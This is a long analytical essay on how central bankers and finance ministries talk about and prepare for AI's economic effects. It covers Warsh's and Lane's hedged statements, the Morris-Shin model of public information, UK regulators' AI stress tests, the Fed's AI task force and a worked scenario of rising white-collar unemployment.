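Warsh said that work and pay will both increase if AI resembles earlier technologies, and in the next sentence he gave a reason to doubt that it will. Without the condition, his answer would be a firm forecast. He also gave no date, and earlier in the hearing he had said that the long term "can be quite far out". If wages fell in 2029, he could say that AI had not followed prior trends or that the long term had not arrived. He could have made the forecast testable by saying, for example, that employment and average pay after inflation would both be higher in 2031 than in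 2026.

Warsh did make one claim that evidence could refute, that AI "hasn't displaced workers at this point". It would be wrong if payroll records showed that AI adopters had laid off more people by mid-2026 than similar firms that had not adopted it. The fall in hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI would not refute it if "displaced" covers only people who lost a job. FedScoop reported in its headline that AI had boosted productivity, but Warsh said only that it seemed to have made workers "a bit more productive" and that it was too early to know whether this would last.

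### Lane in Rome, July 2026

Eight days earlier, Philip Lane of the ECB had ended his discussion of AI and the neutral rate by saying that the net effect "remains uncertain". No future value of the neutral rate could contradict that conclusion. In a footnote, Lane added that his views were not those of the Governing Council, which sets the ECB's rates.

Lane's reasoning is much easier to prove wrong than his conclusion. He called it "hardly realistic" to assume that households know precisely how AI will change their incomes, and so expected their spending to cause little early inflation. He would have been wrong if European households had sharply reduced their saving before their incomes grew, and this had pushed up prices. He also claimed that the neutral rate stays higher only if AI permanently speeds up innovation.

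In March, Lane had opened his Frankfurt speech by saying that AI was "set to" raise both the level of productive capacity and the rate at which it grows. By the rule he gave in July, that would permanently raise the neutral rate. He could still call the net effect uncertain, because he also described forces that would pull the neutral rate down, such as people saving more out of fear for their jobs. But a listener in Rome would not have guessed that he had already leaned towards expecting a lasting rise in growth.

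Reuters' *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years* (2026) reports that Lane qualified his ten-year productivity estimate in March, warning that a long energy shock might slow the gains. The war in the Middle East was already threatening such a shock when he spoke. Testing the estimate in 2036 will also require an estimate of how productivity would have grown without AI.

Lane's speech is more useful to an economist than Warsh's answer, because Lane hedges his conclusion but describes mechanisms that could be proved wrong. Someone deciding whether to take out a mortgage would learn little from either.

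### The case for saying little

Officials have good reasons for this caution. Joachim Nagel of the Bundesbank said in November 2025 that central bankers must be "very cautious" because their words move markets. He now has an AI tool check whether his speeches sound as if he favours higher or lower rates, according to Reuters' *Bundesbank chief uses AI to check dovish-hawkish balance in speeches*. Investment banks run similar tools on everything central bankers publish to try to predict the next decision. If investors concluded from one speech that AI had raised the neutral rate, and mortgage rates rose from 7 to 7.5 percent, a family taking out a $400,000 thirty-year mortgage would pay about $136 more a month, even if the speaker later turned out to be mistaken.

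Central banks also have narrow mandates. Romer and Romer stress that interest rates affect total spending and cannot directly change how much an economy can produce. A rate-setter who was certain that AI would do most human work by 2035 could still do nothing about retraining, taxes or who owns the machines. The Romers judge that the Fed did worst when it tried to solve wider social problems, including inequality.

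Forecasts of structural change also have a poor record. The Romers write that assuming economic relationships have changed for the better "has seldom worked out", though Alan Greenspan's judgement about computers was an exception. Pessimists have done no better. At Jackson Hole, Warsh recalled that for a decade after 2008 many economists thought all the good inventions had been made and that capital would sit idle for lack of things to invest in. John Williams said in Reykjavík that spotting such a change as it happens is "extraordinarily difficult" (Reuters, *Fed's Williams*, 2026).

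Finally, a central bank that campaigns puts its independence at risk. President Trump called for lower rates within days of returning to office in January 2025 and tried to dismiss Lisa Cook from the Fed's board that August. In January 2026 his Justice Department subpoenaed the Fed. The Romers praise Powell for brushing off most of the criticism and for not keeping rates high just to prove his independence. Because Trump's own advisers cite AI as a reason for lower rates, a Fed official who forecasts AI's effect on inflation appears to take a side in a political dispute. Finance ministers do not have this reason to hedge, since they are already politicians.

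### How a public statement can crowd out private judgement

Economists have also worked out why a statement can do harm even when everyone who hears it is rational. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, analysed people who want to act on the truth but also want to act as others do, as investors often must. Each person has some private evidence and hears the same public statement. In their model each person's best choice is

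action = [α × public figure + β(1 − r) × private figure] ÷ [α + β(1 − r)].

Here α is the precision of the public statement and β the precision of the private evidence, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. The term r, between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about matching one another.

Suppose a central bank announces that AI will add 1 percentage point a year to growth, while a firm's own evidence suggests 0.2, and the two sources are equally precise.

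| How much firms care about matching others (r) | Weight on the central bank's figure | Growth the firm plans for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.60 points |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.73 points |
| 0.8 | 83% | 0.87 points |

Each firm knows that all the others heard the central bank, but it cannot see their private evidence, so the announcement is its best guide to what they will do. When many firms rely on their own evidence, their errors tend to cancel out, but an error in the announcement affects them all in the same direction. If gathering evidence costs money, the announcement also gives firms less reason to do it.

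In the example, the announcement still does more good than harm on average, so central banks need not keep quiet about everything. By the formulas, with r at 0.8, silence would be better only if the central bank's information were less than 60 percent as precise as the firms' own, and with r at 0.5 or below it is never better. Svensson (2005), in a reply with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the model favours transparency.

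Whether the model supports hedging about AI depends on the subject. Morris and Shin observe that a central bank knows its own intentions very well but may be no better than others at judging share prices. AI laboratories know much more than any central bank about how capable the next models will be, so the case for reticence on that subject is strong. But a central bank knows exactly how much growth from AI it has put into its own forecast, so on this argument it has the least reason to withhold that figure.

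### Warsh's hall of mirrors

Warsh cited Morris and Shin at Jackson Hole when he argued against forward guidance. In what he called a "hall-of-mirrors problem", the central bank also learns from markets, a step their model leaves out. Suppose a Fed chair announces that AI will bring inflation down. Investors believe it and accept lower yields on government bonds. Fed officials then take the lower yields as independent evidence that inflation is falling, when the yields reflect the officials' own opinion.

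According to Warsh, this makes both sides slower to notice anything new. He pointed to research by the Fed economist Eric Engstrom, who found signs that investors' expectations move away too slowly from the Fed's earlier published projections. Warsh said the resulting mistakes most hurt people without financial assets, who have to live with higher prices or less secure jobs. He also thinks officials who half-promise a path for rates find it harder to depart from it later. In his view, forward guidance was essential in the 2008 crisis but should have a limited role in normal times.

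Since June 2026, under Warsh, the FOMC has dropped forward guidance and cut its rate statement to about 115 words, according to FXStreet's *115 words, six meetings* (2026). Warsh has also suggested holding six scheduled meetings a year, two fewer than now, but the committee has not decided. *Micro Minutes* (2026), by the Richmond Fed economists Cooper-Ohm and O'Trakoun, found that the minutes of his first two meetings were the shortest since September 2008. Anyone trying to learn what the committee thinks about AI therefore has shorter texts to read, and would have fewer if it cut the number of meetings.

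### What hedging costs

If an official would call AI's effects "uncertain" whether or not he privately expected AI to transform the economy, his saying so gives listeners no reason to change their minds. An investor who sees a 10 percent chance of such a transformation within a decade should still think 10 percent after hearing him.

Hedging can also conceal a firm assumption. Warsh left the question of AI's effect on productivity to a task force, but a committee cannot set interest rates without some estimate of potential output, which includes a figure for AI, even if it is zero. In the September projections, the median participant expected one more rise in 2026 and no cuts in 2027, according to EY's *FOMC Meeting, September 15-16* (2026). So before the task force had finished, most of the committee had in effect judged that AI would not create room for lower rates by the end of 2027.

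The Fed gives exact counts when it chooses to. The same projections report that twelve participants expected one more increase in 2026 and four expected half a point, but the Fed describes views on AI as those of "several" or "many" participants. The Congressional Budget Office and Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility publish how much AI adds to their forecasts. Neither sets interest rates, so their words move markets less, but both have shown that an official body can give a number for AI while calling it uncertain.

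### The guidance of 2020 and the inflation of 2021

The strongest evidence for Warsh's position comes from the pandemic. In September 2020 the FOMC expected to keep its rate near zero until employment reached its maximum and inflation had risen to 2 percent and was on track to moderately exceed it. The committee hedged this properly, and the minutes record that the guidance was "not an unconditional commitment" and could change if new risks appeared.

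New risks appeared in 2021, when shortages of computer chips and congestion at ports pushed inflation up before employment had recovered. The committee had not planned for that combination. It left the rate near zero at meeting after meeting because the employment goal had not been met, and did not raise it until March 2022. Inflation passed 7 percent in the middle of that year.

Romer and Romer call this unreasonable partly because of what private forecasters expected at the time. Those forecasters badly underestimated inflation and never expected it to exceed 2.6 percent a year ahead. Yet by the last two meetings of 2021, the Fed was holding its interest rate about 2½ points below neutral, which was too low even given their forecasts.

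The Romers conclude that guidance contributed to the delay, partly because officials seem to have felt some obligation to follow it. Warsh, citing them, said only that guidance "might well have slowed" the response. The Romers put more weight on officials' beliefs that very low inflation could return, that a strong job market had wide social benefits, and that it would not cause much inflation. The last belief should caution anyone who now expects AI to let the economy run faster without inflation, as Warsh did before he took office.

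The episode is also a problem for defenders of hedging. The committee had a written escape clause that left it free to change course, but its forecast and beliefs kept it from using the clause in time. The Romers recommend that policymakers give guidance rarely and plan for a wide range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. For AI, the Fed might explain in advance how it would respond if productivity growth doubled while unemployment rose. At Jackson Hole, Warsh declined to commit to any such rule, saying that economists do not yet understand the economy well enough to write one.

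## Whether caution leaves economic policy unprepared

Outsiders cannot tell from Warsh's refusal to publish a rule whether Fed staff have worked one out in private. How much an institution says about transformative AI does not show how well it has planned for it. Judging how prepared officials are requires concrete evidence of planning beyond their speeches.

### What preparation consists of

An outsider can check at least six things. Each has a precedent from before the current wave of AI.

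| What to look for | What it means | An example unrelated to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Timely data | Figures that arrive soon enough to act on | Weekly US counts of new claims for unemployment benefit |
| Staff who understand AI | People who know what the newest models can do | Bank inspectors trained in computer security |
| Models that can represent fast change | Calculations that don't assume the future will resemble the past | The Bank of England's 2021 climate exercise, which looked thirty years ahead |
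| Stress tests | Working out who would survive a bad case | The Fed's yearly test of large banks |
| Agreed triggers | A number that starts a response without a new debate | Extra weeks of US unemployment benefit when joblessness gets high enough |
| Tools within the mandate | The legal power and money to do something useful | Interest rates for a central bank, taxes and benefits for a government |

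Data, staff, models and stress tests cost little, and an institution can arrange them by itself. Triggers and tools usually need a legislature's approval. Central banks also keep some plans secret, so the lack of a published plan is weaker evidence about preparedness than a published plan would be.

### The quarrel in the British Parliament

The most pointed official complaint came from the Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that questions the Treasury and the Bank of England. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), the MPs called the regulators' approach "wait and see" and said that the public and the financial system faced serious potential harm because regulators were "not doing enough".

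They wanted the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers, to run AI-specific stress tests. They also wanted the Treasury to name the big AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026. That status lets financial regulators oversee companies that are not banks but that many banks depend on. The Treasury had not named any company in the more than a year since the regime began.

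The Treasury Committee released the replies on 16 April in *AI in financial services* (2026). Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, listed a good deal of activity. The Bank and the FCA survey firms about AI every two years, and the Bank meets the industry in a consortium and at round tables. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had published two scenarios of cyberattacks using new AI tools, for firms to test themselves against. Bank staff were working through scenarios for AI's effect on the economy and markets. They were also developing simulations with foreign authorities to find out when AI trading agents would all sell at once.

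Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarizes the other two replies. The FCA pointed to a "sandbox" where firms can try AI on real-world data, and to the Mills Review, a study of how AI will change retail finance into the 2030s. The Treasury replied that existing rules required firms to manage the risks of technology. It also said it was gathering evidence and expected to name the first critical suppliers that year. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, told Computer Weekly that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but that she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury".

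Breeden had a point, because the scenarios and simulations are real preparation. But much of the rest of her list is conversation with the industry, and a survey every two years is slow for this subject, because the length of task that AI can complete grows 64-fold in that time at the rate the Bank cited in July. Six days before Anthropic announced Mythos, Breeden wrote that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow, "potentially rapidly".

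Both institutions then did much of what the MPs had asked. On 10 July the Treasury named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026). Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026) reports that the November additions brought the total to nine. In October the Bank was still only considering an AI stress test, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). By late November it planned to include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how well firms keep services running, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank is also preparing an exercise on how authorities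 would coordinate during several cyberattacks at once.

It is hard to credit the MPs with the stress test, since Mythos would probably have led to one anyway. But their timing was better than the Bank's, because a regulator that had started formal testing in January would have had some results to use in April.

The committee examined the use of AI inside banks and insurers but did not ask what the Treasury would do if AI put a tenth of office workers out of a job.

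### The economists' case for planning now

In a 2023 article in the IMF's magazine, Anton Korinek argued that policymakers should plan for several AI futures at once, because nobody could know which would arrive. He gave each of his two paths to human-level AI a probability above 10 percent, which is high enough to justify planning for them.

Suppose a finance ministry spends $20 million on a small team that drafts emergency laws and checks whether the benefit system could handle millions of new claims. If mass unemployment comes, this preparation gets help to people three months sooner, and each month is worth $10 billion to them. If the chance of mass unemployment is 10 percent, the preparation is worth $3 billion on average, 150 times its cost. If the chance is 1 percent, it is still worth $300 million.

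By the same calculation, a $50 billion retraining programme started today would lose money at either probability if it brought the same $30 billion of benefit in the bad case. People who say that governments should "act now" on transformative AI often confuse this proposal with the previous one, for which the argument is much stronger.

The other main argument against caution comes from Georgieva, who said of AI at Davos in January 2026 that "we don't know how to make it safe". This is weak evidence about economic policy, because AI safety is a job for engineers, AI companies and the governments that regulate them, and the IMF has no special knowledge of it. But if she is right, finance ministries cannot assume that others are handling the problem, and they should plan for the case where a powerful system does damage before anyone has learned to control it.

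### Reasons to wait

Acting early on a wrong forecast can do lasting harm. In 2016 President Obama asked Congress for $4 billion to help states teach computer science in schools, two years after Britain added programming to its school curriculum. Most experts thought both policies sensible. Ten years later, writing software is one of the things AI does best, and teenagers who followed the advice in 2016 now compete with it for their first jobs. Their skills may well prove useful in some other way, but a government that trains people for a particular occupation is guessing which tasks AI will do badly, and those tasks keep changing.

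Central banks also have reason to be cautious because they cannot retrain workers by changing interest rates. If the Fed cut rates to help people displaced by AI, it would also make borrowing for data centres cheaper, which would slightly encourage further displacement.

The third reason is legitimacy. Decisions to tax capital more heavily, pay displaced workers for two years or share out the ownership of machines are choices about who gets what. Voters can remove a finance minister who chooses badly, but not a central bank governor. A governor who campaigned for a wealth tax because of AI would be using an unelected position to push a policy, and would invite politicians to interfere with interest rates in return.

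These are good arguments against acting, but hardly any of them count against preparing, since a government can draft a law without passing it. The one objection that does apply to preparation is that investors might mistake a published plan for a prediction. Experience with bank stress tests suggests they wouldn't. Every stress test of British or American banks includes a severe recession, and share prices don't fall each time because investors think the central bank expects one.

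The argument from legitimacy also has a weakness, because it assumes that elected governments are doing the planning that central banks avoid. In Britain, when MPs asked the Treasury how AI would affect growth, ministers referred them to the Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the economy but does not design policy. Each institution kept properly to its own role, but none was responsible for planning for a bad outcome.

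### The Fed's task force

The Federal Reserve has set up more new arrangements for studying AI than most central banks. In June 2026 Warsh announced five task forces, on communications, the Fed's bond holdings, data, inflation, and productivity and jobs, the last of which covers AI. He told the task forces to "start with first principles" and propose next steps, according to the Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026). Members of the productivity and jobs group get help from Fed staff and report to the FOMC, but work independently of it.

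All three leaders have ties to companies that make or sell AI. Marc Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies, Charles Jones is on leave from Stanford at Anthropic, and Asha Sharma runs Microsoft's Xbox business. Ethan Harris, in *My Warsh decoder ring*, complains that Warsh staffed the group with "true believers" and has not abandoned the argument for rate cuts.

The choice has some merit, because the Fed's economists know little about what next year's models will do and people who work at AI companies know a lot. A group without them would lack staff who understand the technology. But their companies also gain from cheap borrowing, light regulation and optimistic investors. These interests have already limited the role of Jones, the only economist among the three leaders. He attended the group's November conference in San Francisco but did not speak, because Anthropic is preparing to sell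 shares to the public, according to *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026).

Andreessen did speak, and he was less promotional than Harris might have expected. He said that "both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed". He argued that innovation is fast and prices fall in industries such as technology and media, but that regulation and weak competition slow change in health care, education and housing, which take up a large part of family spending. AI may therefore destroy few jobs and add little to growth, which he said the audience could see as good news or as stagnation.

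This is the bottleneck argument again, with the law as the bottleneck, and it suits an investor who wants less regulation. One speaker at the conference gave a reason to doubt it from health care, one of the industries Andreessen considers slow. Erik Wexler, who runs a large non-profit health system, said software for transcribing appointments saves some of his doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. In a fast industry, Max Levchin of the lending company Affirm said AI had made his engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of new features by 80 percent, two ways of stating the same gain. Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe said twice as many new businesses were starting on his platform each week as a year before.

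Stories like these are useful, as Greenspan's conversations with companies were, because they are available long before the national figures. But they come from people who have something to sell or a decision to defend. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026) lists thirteen panellists. Six run companies or health systems, and several are academics, including the Stanford economist Nick Bloom. None represents a trade union or other workers' organization, which is an odd gap for a conference about jobs.

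The five groups' recommendations are due by the end of the year, though Warsh has warned that some may miss the deadline. Even those that meet it will probably come too late for the FOMC's meeting on 8 and 9 December. Warsh has said that the recommendations will not affect current decisions.

The research is harder to separate from this month's vote than he suggested, though keeping the two apart is normally good practice. In July he told Congress that the Fed was thinking about whether AI would add to the workforce or disrupt it "a year or two from now", and about the economy "12 and 18 months from now", according to FedScoop. He estimates that a rate change takes six to twelve months to work, so the question he gave the task force already bears on every rate decision the committee makes.

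### Data, models and stress tests at the Fed

Pringle notes that Fed staff already publish figures on how many firms of each size use AI and how much AI investment adds to the economy. These figures are good measures of adoption and spending, but they don't show what the newest models can do or who has lost work because of them. A separate task force on data will consider new sources of information.

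The staff have also begun modelling fast change, and that work produced the three scenarios in Warsh's November speech. He also voiced a concern he had not raised in earlier remarks, that AI gives more power to "bad actors", and said the Fed was thinking especially about critical infrastructure.

Preparation is weakest on agreed triggers. Warsh declined at Jackson Hole to commit to a rule, though he did promise to look for "more robust rules". A paper from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University considers how a Fed that followed published rules might deal with economic shocks from AI, and how the Fed's culture would have to change for such rules to be transparent. It is hard to choose which indicator a rule should follow, because AI could displace workers and raise growth in the same month. A rule based on unemployment would then call for lower interest rates, while one based on growth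 would call for higher rates.

The Fed's yearly stress test of large banks has the same problem. In recent years it has assumed a deep recession in which unemployment reaches 10 percent and short-term interest rates fall close to zero. A bank that passes should be able to absorb the loan losses from a wave of white-collar unemployment. But in a jobless boom, profits would be high and the Fed might not cut rates, in which case borrowers who had lost their jobs could not refinance cheaply. The usual recession test has not included that combination. The Bank of England's 2027 exercise will not cover it either, because it concerns cyberattacks and disruption to services.

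### The IMF's index and the finance ministries

The IMF's best-known measure of readiness is its AI Preparedness Index, which scores about 170 countries between 0 and 1. It covers digital infrastructure, skills and labour-market policies, innovation and links to the world economy, and regulation, each worth up to 0.25. In the first edition, which used data up to 2023, Singapore scored highest, at 0.80, just ahead of Denmark and the United States.

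The index mainly measures how well a country could adopt AI and gain from it, which is useful to know, especially for poor countries with slow internet and few engineers. It is a poor guide to how a country would cope if AI moved too fast. Denmark and the United States score almost the same, yet Denmark pays unemployed members of an insurance fund for up to two years, while most American states stop after 26 weeks. The index also leaves out whether the finance ministry has a plan for falling wage income, and whether the government could tell if AI was causing job losses.

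Finance ministries have planned in most detail for attracting investment and keeping payment systems safe. The G7's tabletop exercises cover risks in the financial system, and the G20's request to the OECD covers taxes and how readily companies grow. Ministries have given much less attention to the tax base, even though a shift of income from wages to profits could reduce tax revenue by more than faster growth would add. A ministry could start with little effort by publishing one budget scenario in which output grows quickly and wages do not.

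### A year of rising white-collar unemployment

Suppose that in January American firms start to replace office staff with AI agents and stop hiring graduates for office work. The number of unemployed people rises by 400,000 a month. Output grows by 4 percent over the year because firms produce more with fewer people. The labour force is about 170 million, so the unemployment rate rises by a little over 0.2 points a month, from 4 percent to 6.8 percent in December. Unemployment would be rising slightly faster than in 2008, but the scenario is far milder than Barr's jobless boom.

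Job sites and payroll companies would see signs of rising unemployment first. The job site Indeed, whose chief economist spoke at the Fed's November conference, would notice vacancies for office jobs disappearing within weeks. Among official figures, the weekly count of new benefit claims would change first. If everyone in the example claimed, the count would rise by about 92,000 a week from its usual level of around 220,000, an unmistakable increase. But graduates who have never had a job generally cannot claim. If they made up half of the newly unemployed, the rise would be 46,000, which could be mistaken for an ordinary weak period in the job market.

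The monthly unemployment rate would settle the matter by spring. Claudia Sahm, a former Fed economist, proposed in 2019 that a recession has probably begun when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous year. In the example, the gap is 0.47 points in March and 0.7 in April, so the rule would signal a recession in early May, when the government publishes April's figure.

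Officials would then know that unemployment was rising but not why. The Stanford study of payroll records came out almost three years after the change it described had begun. The usual forecasting rules would not help, because under them unemployment falls by about half a percentage point for each point of growth above potential. If potential growth were 2 percent and actual growth 4 percent, a forecaster would expect unemployment to fall from 4 percent to 3 percent when it was actually rising toward 6.8 percent.

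The Fed's decision would depend on how officials explain the extra 2.8 points of unemployment. Taylor's rule in its full form also subtracts half of any shortfall of output below potential. With a neutral rate of 1 percent and inflation of 3 percent, it gives an interest rate of 4.5 percent when there is no shortfall. If officials treat the extra unemployment as spare capacity, the shortfall is about 5.6 percent by the usual rule of thumb, and the interest rate should be 1.7 percent. If they decide instead that the displaced workers' skills no longer match the jobs available, there is no shortfall and the rate should stay at 4.5 percent. In Warsh's displacement scenario, as Inquisitr reports it, unemployment rises above the level consistent with full employment. That suggests he would lean towards cutting, but his inflation target would be a reason not to.

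| Who | First clear sign | What they could do | When it would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| State benefit offices | More claims, by February | Pay regular unemployment benefit | Within weeks, for those who qualify |
| Federal Reserve | The April unemployment rate, in early May | Cut interest rates from June | Between December and the following June |
| Bank regulators | Missed loan payments, by summer | Let banks draw on spare capital to keep lending | Within weeks |
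| Congress | The same figures as the Fed | Extend and raise benefits, pay for training, change taxes | As soon as it can agree |

Congress has the right tools, but how quickly it uses them varies a great deal. In March 2020 it passed emergency benefits two weeks after the president declared a national emergency. In the recession that began in December 2007, it did not pass such benefits until the end of June 2008. A year of rising profits and output would look much less like an emergency than either of those periods.

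Until Congress acted, people would depend on benefits that serve low-paid workers better than well-paid ones. A manager in Florida who earned $1,600 a week would get at most $275 a week, for as little as twelve weeks. Britain would see the problem sooner because its tax authority counts payroll employees every month, but its benefits would not be much higher. Universal Credit, the main benefit for people with low incomes, excludes households with more than £16,000 in savings, and the benefit based on past contributions pays under £100 a week for up to six months. In Canada, benefits last longer when unemployment is higher in the claimant's region, so part of the response would start without a vote.

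The United States also has a trigger for extra weeks, but it would take effect too late. States must offer more weeks when the share of insured workers on benefits reaches 5 percent and is well above its level in earlier years. In the example, that share peaks at just under 3 percent, even if everyone claims. States may also choose a trigger based on total unemployment, which requires a three-month average of at least 6.5 percent. The national average reaches that level in December, and the government publishes December's rate in January. Somebody who lost a job the previous January would have run out of benefits in July.

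Congress could close that gap by tying the extra weeks of benefits to Sahm's half-point rule, which would make them available in May, before the first people ran out. The rule does give false alarms, as it did in the summer of 2024, when unemployment drifted up and no recession followed. A false alarm like that would cost little, because few people stay out of work for more than six months when jobs are easy to find. In a real recession, the extra weeks would help pay the rent for people who had lost office jobs through no fault of their own.
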